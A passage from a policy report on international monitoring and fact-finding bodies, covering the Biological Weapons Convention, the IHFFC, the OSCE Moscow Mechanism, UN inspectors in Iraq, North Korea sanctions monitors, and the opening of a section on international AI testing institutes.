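The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. The talks collapsed, and governments have not agreed on a replacement.

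In 2006 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention created an Implementation Support Unit with three staff. The unit organises meetings, collects the declarations that governments choose to make and helps members carry out the convention. It cannot check whether the declarations are true.

CBW Events (2026), a reporting service that follows the talks, points out that biological weapons have nevertheless not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. It may be right, but nobody can be sure how well the convention has worked when nobody is checking compliance. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

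The roster fills only part of this gap, because it is for investigating the use of biological weapons. If one country suspects another of growing anthrax in a secret laboratory, the Secretary-General cannot use the Mechanism to send a team to look. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Security Council, under the convention, to set up a commission to investigate. The Council voted the proposal down. The kind of inspectorate that governments negotiated until 2001 might at least have visited the laboratories and reported what was there.

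Even investigating the use of a biological weapon would be harder than the investigation in Syria. All three missions under the current guidelines dealt with chemical weapons, which make people ill within minutes or hours at an identifiable place. A disease may take days or weeks to appear, by which time the victims have travelled, and the team would first have to work out whether the outbreak was natural. UNODA led a discussion of this problem at a health security conference in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026. The WHO could help again, but the OPCW's inspectors and laboratories specialise in chemicals, so the team would have to draw much more heavily on the roster.

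The roster does not seem to have kept governments from creating a proper inspectorate. The roster had been idle for nine years when the protocol failed, and the United States objected to the inspections themselves. Governments are now discussing verification again in a working group set up in 2022. The group was still negotiating its report in August 2026, and CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) described much left to do before a December deadline. The report then goes to the convention's next review conference, or to an earlier special conference if members request one, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

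If governments did agree on a verification body, it could draw on laboratories on the roster that have taken part in quality exercises and experts who have practised taking samples under UN rules. But routine inspectors would also need to know how vaccine plants and research laboratories operate, and how somebody might hide a weapons programme inside one. UNODA does not train its experts for that, because they deploy under the Mechanism only after an alleged attack.

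## Two fact-finding mechanisms that lay almost unused for decades

The UN Secretary-General can open an investigation of a chemical or biological attack without a vote. Two other fact-finding mechanisms date from the early 1990s and start under very different rules. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission examines serious violations of the laws of war and normally needs the consent of the governments involved. The Moscow Mechanism belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum of 57 states that includes Russia and the United States. It produces expert reports on human rights, and a small group of states can start one even if all the others object.

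Nobody used the commission until 2017, and it has had two cases in total. States used the Moscow Mechanism nine times in its first thirty years and another nine times between March 2022 and May 2026.

### The consent rule

The commission comes from Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions' rules for wars between states. Braverman's *Fact-Finding in International Law* describes a serious rift among the negotiators between governments that wanted compulsory inquiries and those that regarded them as an intolerable intrusion on their sovereignty.

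Under the compromise, a state can declare in advance that it accepts the commission's inquiries, but only in relation to other states that have made the same declaration. If both sides in a war have made it, either side, or any third state that has also made it, can request an inquiry without further consent. Otherwise, a party to the conflict can request an inquiry, but the other parties must agree to it. According to Braverman, many of the commission's members believe that the drafters set these conditions so that the commission would never operate.

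The commission needed acceptances from twenty states to begin and became operative in 1992. By early 2018 it had 76, according to Cristina Azzarello and Matthieu Niederhauser on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Its 15 members serve five-year terms and include doctors, judges, senior military officers, diplomats and law professors. Switzerland provides the secretariat because it is the depositary of the Geneva Conventions, and the states that have accepted the commission share its running costs. A government that requests an inquiry must advance the money for it. The commission keeps no standing force of investigators, so it presumably costs very little to maintain compared with the test-ban organisation.

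Frits Kalshoven, who presided over the commission from 1997 to 2001, called it a "sleeping beauty". In 2015, after an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, the commission offered its services but could not get the necessary consent.

Governments wanted facts about wars and atrocities during these years but got them elsewhere. Braverman counts 79 fact-finding mandates from UN bodies since 1963, including 36 from the Human Rights Council, and only five had the express consent of the state under investigation. Azzarello and Niederhauser write that the commission was little known and had no large organisation supporting it.

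### The mine at Pryshyb

On 23 April 2017, an OSCE armoured vehicle hit a mine near Pryshyb, in a part of eastern Ukraine outside government control. The explosion killed a paramedic and injured two other people, all on patrol with the OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission, which had been observing the conflict since 2014. Austria, which chaired the OSCE that year, wanted to get the commission working. In a report for *Support of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*, from the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, Austria says it suggested using the commission's "good offices".

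In diplomacy, good offices usually means helping the sides in a dispute talk to each other. Article 90 lets the commission hold inquiries and also use its good offices to help restore "an attitude of respect" for the Geneva Conventions. The consent rule refers only to an "enquiry". The commission therefore treated the OSCE's request as a use of good offices, which on its reading needed no consent from the warring parties, and then carried out what was in practice an investigation.

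The OSCE and the commission signed a memorandum on 18 May, and the OSCE agreed to reimburse the commission's expenses. Alfredo Labbé, a Chilean diplomat and the commission's vice-president, led a team that examined the site and the vehicle, interviewed witnesses and studied the injuries. He presented the report on 7 September.

The team concluded that a recently laid anti-tank mine was the most likely cause, according to the OSCE (2017). The monitors were probably not the target, because they rarely used that road and had planned the patrol late. Civilians did use the road, so anyone who had recently mined it had broken the laws of war. The team had no mandate to say who was responsible, and some evidence had disappeared before it reached the site. Only the OSCE's Secretary General and its Permanent Council, where member states' delegations meet each week, received the full report, while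 the public received a summary.

Braverman thinks the finding eased tensions, allowed the monitors to continue and made private talks about mines possible. She had only the summary, so the claim about talks is hard to check. The monitors stayed for almost five more years. All the OSCE's members had to agree to renew the monitors' mandate every year, and Russia blocked the renewal in 2022, as Chernenko reports.

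The consent rule was less of an obstacle than it looks. Braverman writes that an ordinary inquiry would have been impossible without Russia's consent, but she also dates Russia's withdrawal of its declaration to 2019. In 2017 both Russia and Ukraine had accepted the commission in advance, and Ukraine or any of dozens of other states could have asked for an inquiry into Russian conduct at any time since 2014. None did, though Russia would no doubt have replied that it was not a party to the conflict. The OSCE needed the workaround mainly because it is neither a state nor a party to the war.

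Good offices also gave the investigators no right to enter Pryshyb. Whoever controlled the area had to let them in.

### The convoy in Gaza

On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones struck an aid convoy in Gaza and killed seven people working with the charity World Central Kitchen. This time the commission approached governments itself, offering its good offices to Australia, Britain, Canada, Palestine, Poland and the United States. Poland accepted on 11 April. Israel has never accepted the commission's competence, so an ordinary inquiry would have needed its consent.

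Poland signed a memorandum with the commission on 20 June and received a confidential report on 18 October, according to the Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025). The findings are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how good the work was or whether Israel contributed to it. Australia, which had also lost a citizen, appointed its own special adviser and published the result in DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024), two months before Poland received its report.

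Braverman defends confidentiality by arguing that armies share more with investigators who will not publish. That makes sense when the report goes to the two sides in a war. But Poland was not fighting in Gaza, and Israel had less reason to confide in investigators working for a third government.

In August 2026 the Israeli army decided not to open a criminal investigation. Its inquiry had found that the troops mistakenly believed Hamas had taken control of the convoy, according to Israel National News. That month Radosław Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister who had signed the memorandum, was still protesting about a "failure of accountability" (Notes from Poland, 2026). The commission does not assign criminal responsibility, so his complaint is not really about its work, but the complaint does suggest that Poland got little public leverage from the report.

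The legal basis for this kind of mission can also be challenged. Braverman notes that the commission's own rules say it may offer good offices after an inquiry, which would restore the consent requirement. The negotiators also deliberately set a high bar. But UN General Assembly resolutions have long mentioned the two powers separately, and since 2018 they have noted the Ukraine mission with approval. Braverman expects the commission's reading to survive because anyone is unlikely to overturn it. She is probably right, but any government that dislikes a report can easily use these objections to justify ignoring it.

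### How a few states can start the Moscow Mechanism

The members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (now the OSCE) agreed on the Moscow Mechanism in the Soviet capital in October 1991, weeks after a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev had failed. Members take almost every decision by consensus, but Bílková and Šteinerte (2025), in *A New Era for the OSCE Moscow Mechanism Following the 2022 Invasion*, say that the drafters deliberately made an exception for the mechanism because serious violations of international law might be at stake.

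Missions can start in several ways, which Benedek (2025), in *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE*, sets out.

| How a mission starts | Whose agreement it needs | Experts | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state invites experts to its own territory | That state | Up to three | Preferably three weeks |
| Other states ask it to invite experts | That state | Up to three | Preferably three weeks |
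| The state declines to invite them | Six other states | One to three | Two weeks |
| Urgent case, a "particularly serious threat" to human rights commitments | Ten other states | One to three | Two weeks |

In the last two situations, the accused state may appoint one of the experts within six days. If it refuses, the expert the other states chose works alone. The accused state then has two weeks to add its comments before the report goes to the Permanent Council for discussion. The Council does not vote on the report, so no government can block it at any stage.

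The mechanism needs little upkeep between missions. The OSCE's human rights office in Warsaw (ODIHR) keeps a list of government-nominated experts, which in January 2025 had 84 names from 19 of the 57 states. The rules require at least 45 experts for the mechanism to operate, so governments could still let it lapse by neglecting the list. The states that start a mission pay most of its cost.

### Counting the uses

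ODIHR's *Human dimension mechanism* lists seventeen uses up to January 2026. Another followed in May, according to ODIHR's *Ukraine appoints three experts following the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026).

| Years | Uses | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 5 | Croatia and Bosnia; Estonia; Moldova; Serbia and Montenegro; NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia |
| 2000–2017 | 2 | Turkmenistan; Belarus |
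| 2018–2021 | 2 | Chechnya; Belarus |
| 2022–May 2026 | 9 | The war in Ukraine (six times); Russia; Belarus; Georgia |

Other sources give different totals, mostly because they were published earlier. Benedek counts fifteen uses, as do Bílková and Šteinerte, because the July 2025 case had not yet happened or came too late to include. For the war in Ukraine, *The Moscow Mechanism*, an article from the Institute for War & Peace Reporting (IWPR), gives five uses, while the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Special Envoy Carina Ödebrink statement on the invocation of the Moscow Mechanism* (2026) calls the May 2026 case the sixth. Neither includes the 2022 report on repression inside Russia.

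The one real disagreement is over Russia's 1999 complaint about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. ODIHR counts the complaint as a use of the Moscow Mechanism. Benedek notes that no report is available and that other sources count it only as a use of the Vienna Mechanism, an older procedure for putting written questions to a government. Without the 1999 case, the total is seventeen.

The early missions had mixed results. Estonia and Moldova asked experts to review their laws on citizenship and minorities. The first mission to the former Yugoslavia reported on Croatia but could not enter Bosnia for security reasons. Another, on Serbia and Montenegro, failed because the Yugoslav government would not cooperate. A follow-up mission in 1993 proposed a war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the UN Security Council later created.

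### The missions on Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 3 March, 45 states asked Ukraine to invite a mission, and it agreed. Because Ukraine was the host, the mission did not need Russia's consent. Ukraine appointed three experts on 14 March, and they delivered their report on 4 April. They found clear patterns of unlawful killing, rape and deportation, mostly by Russian forces.

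Later missions examined the following months of the war, the transfer of children to Russia, the detention of civilians and the treatment of prisoners of war. In July 2026, the most recent mission found that Russia had militarised and indoctrinated Ukrainian children as state policy, according to Babel's *The OSCE Moscow Mechanism has recognized that Russia’s militarization of Ukrainian children*.

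The United States joined the first four requests on the war but not those of July 2025 and May 2026. Forty-one states still backed each of the later two requests, and the missions went ahead because the procedure does not depend on American support.

However, a low threshold also makes the mechanism less credible. European and North American states have started most of the missions, and the state that invites a mission chooses its experts. The first two mandates on Ukraine covered violations by either side, while the next two covered only Russian conduct. Russia calls the mechanism "outdated and redundant" and questions the experts' independence. It would probably do so whatever the mandate, but governments outside the Western group may find the charge easier to believe when the mandate covers only one side.

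### What the experts say about the work

Between them, Bílková and Šteinerte served on the first four missions on Ukraine. Benedek worked alone on Chechnya in 2018 and Belarus in 2020, then served on the first Ukraine mission. All three support the mechanism but describe serious limits.

Russia refused every request to cooperate, so the experts could not visit the territory it occupied or reach some victims and witnesses. They relied on interviews, official statements and material from other organisations. The first mission on Ukraine did not visit the country, but the next three did. Russia and Belarus had not cooperated with Benedek on his earlier missions either.

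Lack of access matters less for this kind of work than it would for verifying an arms or AI agreement, because refugees and released prisoners can describe what happened to them and satellites can photograph graves. Experts outside a data centre have far fewer ways to find out what it is computing.

Time was also short. The first mission on Ukraine finished just as evidence of the killings at Bucha was emerging and could not examine them in any depth, so the same states had to start a second mission in June. The rules allow some extra time when the host cooperates, but Bílková and Šteinerte say nobody has used it. They think the speed outweighs the drawbacks, because the reports are often the first from international experts on their subject. Benedek also values the speed but finds the mandates too broad for the time available. He wants narrower questions and better briefing for the experts.

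The experts get almost no research help. ODIHR arranges travel, translation and light editing, and each expert receives a lump sum that has to cover any assistants. Benedek also notes that there are no rules for protecting witnesses and evidence.

Nobody systematically checks what happens after a report, and Bílková and Šteinerte concede that this makes its effect hard to judge. Still, the European Court of Human Rights has relied on the reports' findings, and Benedek's Belarus report led nineteen states to support a group that preserves evidence for future trials.

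Mikhail Savva, a Ukrainian human rights expert, makes the strongest claim. He told IWPR that families had much less trouble retrieving children from Russian institutions after the 2023 report. But the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for President Putin over the deportations could explain the change at least as well. The court issued it in March 2023, about seven weeks before the experts presented their findings.

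### Whether the wait paid off

Bílková and Šteinerte argue that the Moscow Mechanism has been reborn, and they stress that nobody had to amend it. Governments accepted it in the unusual autumn of 1991, and it still worked when almost everything else in the OSCE had stopped. This is a good argument for patience, because Russia would almost certainly refuse to create such a procedure today, and the OSCE could not adopt one without Russia's agreement. In December 2026 the organisation was deadlocked over the war and had not settled who would chair it next, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia-Ukraine tensions flare as OSCE meets amid uncertainty* (2026).

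The objection is that both mechanisms went unused in most of the conflicts they could have investigated. The commission was available during the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, but investigated none of them. Its two cases each concerned a single incident. ODIHR's list shows no use of the Moscow Mechanism over the 2008 war or over eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2021, although ten states would have been enough to invoke it. Western governments may have held back because they still needed Russia's agreement to keep monitors in Ukraine. After February 2022 they had much less cooperation with Russia to lose.

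The Moscow Mechanism's easy trigger let governments act within a week once they wanted to, though it did not guarantee that anyone would use it. The commission's supporters waited just as long and then had to stretch the meaning of "good offices" to get it any work. Its history is weak support for keeping a body whose mandate depends on the accused party's consent, even if the body costs little. The Moscow Mechanism is stronger support, although its members kept only a rule and a list of names for thirty years.

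## Two monitoring bodies that were closed: Iraq and North Korea

The Moscow Mechanism was still there in 2022 partly because nobody had to vote to keep it. The two bodies discussed here depended on the UN Security Council. In 2007 the Council closed its weapons inspectorate for Iraq, which had been idle for four years but still had trained staff and several hundred experts on call. In 2024 Russia ended the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, and eleven governments set up a team to replace it. These closures give some idea of what governments lose when they shut a monitoring body and how much they can rebuild.

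### An inspectorate built in a hurry

The first UN inspectorate for Iraq is good evidence that governments can create such a body after the need for it arises. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council told Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA could check the nuclear sites, but no inspectorate existed for the rest, because governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), and inspectors were working in Iraq within about two months.

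Iraq had just lost a war and could not easily refuse the inspectors. Member governments also lent their own specialists. *Preserving UNMOVIC* (Findlay 2004) estimates that about 3,000 inspectors served over eight years.

UNSCOM was also effective. *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (Rosenberg, 2004) describes a 1995 letter in which the Iraqi official who dealt with the inspectors listed the weapons projects Iraq was still hiding. By 1998 UNSCOM had found and destroyed everything on the list.

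But relying on borrowed staff made UNSCOM easier to discredit. Iraq used allegations that some inspectors were gathering intelligence as an excuse to expel the Americans and then everyone else. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

### Three years of waiting, then three weeks

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until late 2002. In the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, verification specialist Trevor Findlay describes how UNMOVIC used the time. It hired its inspectors as UN employees, so that they answered to no government, and trained them itself. It reviewed UNSCOM's records, chose the sites to visit first, and set up teams that mixed nuclear, chemical, biological and missile experts. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but promised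 to give them none in return.

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council threatened Iraq with serious measures if it did not comply. The first inspectors reached Baghdad less than three weeks later and began inspections two days after that. Iraq did not keep them out of any site, and by 17 March 2003 they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which UN inspectors had never visited before.

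UNMOVIC is some of the best evidence that an inspectorate with nothing to inspect can stay ready. But it had a particular country to prepare for, a large archive on that country and a secure income, which most idle bodies lack. Iraq gave the inspectors access mainly because American and British troops were gathering nearby, and preparation alone would not have secured that access. The UN's 2013 team for Syria also assembled quickly, but then waited more than four months to be let in.

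The inspectors found no sign that Iraq had restarted its banned programmes, apart from some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which they were destroying when they had to leave. The United States and Britain invaded anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of 1,400 specialists, then searched for weapons and found no stockpiles either. Unlike the monitors in Korea, who failed because they saw almost nothing, UNMOVIC saw enough to reach the right conclusion, but the governments whose decision mattered most did not believe it.

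### Idle in New York

UNMOVIC never went back to Iraq. From New York, it used satellite images to monitor former weapons sites and tried to trace equipment that people had carried off after the war. It kept training inspectors, revised its plan for long-term monitoring and organised its archives. The staff also compiled a history, more than 1,000 pages long, of Iraq's weapons programmes and the lessons of inspecting them. They issued a summary in June 2006 and the history itself on 27 June 2007, after removing details that could help another country build weapons.

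Findlay's article for the Arms Control Association, written sometime between late 2004 and mid-2007, gives an annual budget of about $12 million and a headquarters staff of 60. The roster had 383 experts, 33 of whom worked at headquarters, and 11 laboratories around the world had agreed to analyse samples.

These numbers had barely fallen since the inspections stopped. In an earlier article, Findlay counted 51 staff in February 2004 and a roster of 350 people from 55 countries in November 2003. He took the steady roster as a sign that governments would go on offering people for inspections that might never happen. That may be too hopeful, since leaving a name on a list takes a government very little effort. According to Rosenberg, in early 2004 about 25 inspectors could leave within 24 hours, and UNMOVIC could mobilise the experts on its roster within one or two weeks.

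Nobody tested those figures later. In 2004, Findlay wrote that UNMOVIC had spent a year "gazing at its navel", and he was already worried that it would decline as its best people left for more useful jobs.

The $12 million came from Iraqi oil revenue, which the UN held in a special account. Other governments paid nothing towards the upkeep, so it is hard to say whether they valued the inspectors enough to pay for them. Iraq had an obvious reason to want the inspectorate closed and the balance returned.

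### Proposals to keep the inspectors

In *Preserving UNMOVIC*, Findlay considered three places that could keep UNMOVIC's skills. One was the UN's small disarmament department, which could combine them with the Secretary-General's roster for investigating chemical and biological attacks. But the inspectors would lose their independence and have to compete for money in the General Assembly's finance committees, where developing countries might cut a service that they feared or thought a luxury. The department would also need much stricter control of secrets before the IAEA would work closely with it. And the Secretary-General could lose the trust of major governments if his own staff investigated them.

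Findlay thought it more sensible to keep UNMOVIC under the Security Council and widen its mandate. Its name did not mention Iraq, and its structure had worked. A new agency could also take over its capabilities, but this third option raised many of the same difficulties. Wherever the body was placed, he wanted it to have a small core staff, trained inspectors on call and an arrangement with outside laboratories. He suggested paying for it with an endowment from wealthy governments and private foundations.

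Estimates of the staff needed varied widely. Ron Cleminson, a Canadian who sat on UNMOVIC's advisory board, proposed 276 people. Rosenberg thought 30 to 35 inspectors and technical experts would be enough, with fewer than 20 others for support. At UNMOVIC's average cost per head, a staff of about 50 would have cost around $10 million a year, well under a tenth of what the test-ban organisation spends now.

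Rosenberg also suggested that between crises such a body could keep a database of past inspections, follow new detection technology, and agree in advance how to work with other organisations. A government facing an accusation could invite inspectors in to clear its name, and she wanted the Secretary-General to be able to send them without a vote in the Council.

The best argument for all this was that no other international inspectorate covered biological weapons or missiles. The argument was much stronger for biological weapons, which a treaty already banned. No treaty limits the range of a country's missiles, and the Council had imposed the 150-kilometre limit on Iraq alone, so missile inspectors would have had no rule to check anywhere else.

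In May 2007, Cleminson (2007), in *International Verification of WMD Proliferation*, was still urging that UNMOVIC's legacy "should not be lost by default". The last appeal came on the day UNMOVIC closed, when Richard Butler, who had led UNSCOM from 1997 to 1999, asked for a permanent UN office that would analyse weapons programmes and carry out some inspections outside the existing treaties (Butler, 2007). Butler said the office would cost little but gave no figure. An American committee had proposed something similar twelve years earlier.

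### Why the Council closed it

The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate on 29 June 2007 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining. The United States and Britain, which proposed the resolution, reported in a joint letter that all appropriate steps had been taken to find and destroy Iraq's known weapons. The letter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007), relied heavily on the Iraq Survey Group. The British ambassador added that UNMOVIC had been unable to do its work properly for some time. Iraq now had an elected government, which had been asking for the closure since 2005.

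This was a strong case for ending inspections in Iraq, but it had little bearing on whether the UN should keep inspectors for use elsewhere. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, Indonesia was the only Council member to say it hoped the UN would retain the expertise. The resolution merely encouraged governments to "maintain similar expertise for the future".

Sources seem to conflict on Britain's position. In early 2004, Findlay and Rosenberg both listed Britain among the supporters of keeping UNMOVIC's capabilities. However, the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC* reports that Britain and the United States had been pushing to end the mandate since shortly after the invasion. Perhaps Britain wanted to end the Iraq mission but keep the inspectors for other work. If so, it had given up on keeping them by 2007.

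Russia abstained because UNMOVIC had never certified that Iraq was disarmed. Russia also wanted to know what had happened to some missiles the inspectors had not managed to destroy. UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, told the Council that a "residue of uncertainty" remained. UNMOVIC had lost track of more than 7,900 pieces of equipment with both civilian and military uses, and somebody had broken into the main chemical weapons site since inspectors sealed it in 1994. He said sampling and interviews might have settled some of the open questions, but not all.

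Russia's objection was reasonable in principle but had no practical effect. UNMOVIC could not certify anything without returning to Iraq, which the United States had been unwilling to allow. Russia could have vetoed the closure and left the inspectors idle in New York, but it evidently did not care enough to do so.

### What happened to the staff, roster and archives

A month after the vote, 14 employees remained to sort the archives, on contracts that ran until 10 October 2007 unless the UN extended them. They had to deal with missile engines, artillery shells and bombs as well as paper and computer files. Most of the documents contained some information that could help a weapons programme, so the resolution required strict control over them. The remaining money went to Iraq.

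The Security Council praised the roster in its resolution but did not transfer it to anyone. The experts had jobs elsewhere and kept their skills only as long as they happened to use them. Åke Sellström, a veteran of both inspectorates, led the UN team in Syria six years later.

Closing UNMOVIC probably did little lasting damage to chemical and nuclear inspection, because the OPCW and the IAEA already employed inspectors, but no equivalent body existed for biological weapons. UNMOVIC had biological inspectors with field experience and a full-time staff to train more, and the UN let them go without deciding who would do that work. Rosenberg had warned in 2004 that without a standing inspectorate, the Secretary-General would have to send a hastily assembled team with uneven training whose members had never worked together. The UN is still trying to avoid this with two-week courses that depend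 on voluntary donations.

A permanent inspectorate might not have had much to do. If a government resisted an inspection, the Security Council would still have had to order it, and any permanent member could have vetoed the order to protect itself or a friend. Russia used its veto to protect North Korea in March 2024, when it blocked the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on the country.

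### How Russia ended the North Korea panel

The UN Security Council created its panel of experts on North Korea in 2009, after the country's second nuclear test. The panel's eight members investigated breaches of UN sanctions and reported to the Council's sanctions committee. Crisis Group notes that the panel always included experts from Japan, South Korea and the Council's five permanent members. It published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024.

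The Security Council had unanimously renewed the North Korea expert panel's one-year mandate for 14 years, but Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia called the panel biased and the sanctions out of date, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia had wanted the sanctions to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them, which the United States would not accept.

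Western governments attributed the veto to the fact that the panel had begun investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia for the war in Ukraine. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. The panel closed on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force and the committee still exists (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*).

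The voting rule mattered as much as the politics. UNMOVIC stayed open for four years while the Council disagreed about it, because closing it took a new resolution. The North Korea panel needed a new resolution to continue, so a single veto ended it. Regular renewal is a sensible way to close bodies that are no longer useful, but in the Security Council it also lets any permanent member close a monitor that starts investigating it.

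The panel was already working poorly before the veto. Its coordinator until April 2023 describes its problems in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024). The sanctions committee had not acted on any of the panel's enforcement recommendations since 2017. All the experts had to agree before the panel could publish, which let the Russian and Chinese members remove findings they disliked. Its computers were obsolete. Governments were sharing less intelligence with the panel because they expected those two members to block its use.

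He still thought the reports were worth having. They explained to most governments what the sanctions required and helped customs officers in many countries. Banks and insurers used the names of companies, ships and account holders in them to cut off sanctions evaders. He argued that monitors could work better outside the UN, though they would lose the UN's authority and some of its protection from lawsuits.

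### A replacement in thirteen months

Eleven governments announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on 16 October 2024, five and a half months after the panel closed, in the *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2024), published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO. The team's steering committee first met on 19 February 2025, according to the *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) Steering Committee Inaugural Meeting Joint Statement* (2025), published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The team released its first report on 29 May, thirteen months after the panel closed.

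| | UN panel | Replacement team |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Security Council resolution | Joint statement by eleven governments |
| Membership | Eight experts, including one each from China and Russia | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States |
| What it needed to continue | A Council vote every year | The support of its members |
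| Reports | 20 between 2010 and 2024 | Three by September 2026 |

Thirteen months is quick for a new international body, but MSMT had an easier start than most. UN sanctions already defined what counted as a violation, and its eleven member governments had long collected intelligence on North Korea and did not need permission to enter any site. The panel's absence still mattered during those months, because North Korea sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 and more than 11,000 troops late that year, according to MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025).

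Because the panel had closed, no international body was publishing regular findings on those shipments while they grew, though the panel's reports would not have stopped them.

### What the team gained and lost

In some ways the replacement is more outspoken than the old panel. Its first report was almost entirely about Russia. The second, MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money, a finding that a Chinese expert on the old panel could have blocked. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) warned when the replacement began that its members might go easy on China to protect their trade, or on Russia while Washington was trying to arrange a ceasefire in Ukraine, but that has not obviously happened.

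The second report also drew on information from cybersecurity and cryptocurrency companies. It estimated that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. According to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), the report brought together scattered evidence on North Korea's overseas IT workers and gave a firmer idea of what they earn.

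Outsiders often cannot check the MSMT's evidence. The first report attributes many of its claims about weapons to "an MSMT participating state", without naming the state or explaining how it got the information. One such claim is that Russian ships carried up to 9 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group that the report also cites, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million over a longer period. The two estimates may not count exactly the same ammunition, but readers cannot tell which is more accurate.

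The UN panel also started from governments' intelligence. Its former coordinator says that it corroborated this material before publishing, and its experts could sometimes examine evidence directly. In April 2024, the panel's last month, three of them went to Ukraine to investigate the missile that had hit Kharkiv, and concluded that it was North Korean. The Russian and Chinese experts made the panel's work harder, but a finding that survived their objections was hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* predicted that many countries would distrust Western reports even when the evidence was clear.

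In its third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the MSMT tried to address some of this. The team notified 35 countries before publishing and printed replies that contained new information, much as the UN panel gave those it accused a chance to respond. The report estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad in at least 17 countries, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most were in China, where the estimate runs from 20,000 to 70,000. Such wide ranges suggest that the team has limited information about the country that matters most, and China has no duty to help narrow them.

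The lack of legal standing may matter less than it seems. According to the former coordinator, governments that helped North Korea evade sanctions never sent the UN panel a useful reply either. Legal standing matters more with countries that have no stake in the dispute, because they could answer a UN request without appearing to take the West's side.

North Korea has rejected the new team as an American-backed body that is interfering unlawfully, according to Hou (2026), *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 eleven countries and the European Union cited the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions. Those governments can punish companies that want to do business with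 them, but they cannot add names to the UN list without the agreement of Russia and China.

The Lowy Institute suggests that governments could set up similar teams when the Council deadlocks over other sanctions. That seems plausible where they can gather the facts from outside the sanctioned country. It would not have worked for UNMOVIC, whose inspectors needed to enter factories in Iraq.

Even the team's eleven member governments would prefer the old panel. In September 2026 they urged the Security Council to bring it back "in the same strength and structure", according to the FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*. That would also bring back the Russian and Chinese experts and their power to block findings, which the former coordinator wanted to escape. The governments apparently think the UN's authority outweighs this drawback.

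## International bodies for testing and verifying AI

The inspectors in Iraq and the experts on North Korea could check compliance because the Security Council had already set the rules. No comparable rules exist for AI, but governments have created two international bodies that a later agreement might draw on. The first, founded in 2024, is a network of national institutes that test AI models. The second is a UN scientific panel whose members took office in 2026. Neither can enter a data centre, demand a company's records or make a government answer a question, so both rely on what others publish or agree to show them.

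### The network of national institutes

The network's ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, the only country close to the United States in AI, is not a member. The national institutes do the testing, and the network lets them compare methods.

Agreements with leading AI companies give some of the institutes access that other public bodies lack, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House. The companies made these agreements voluntarily, and with individual institutes rather than with the network.

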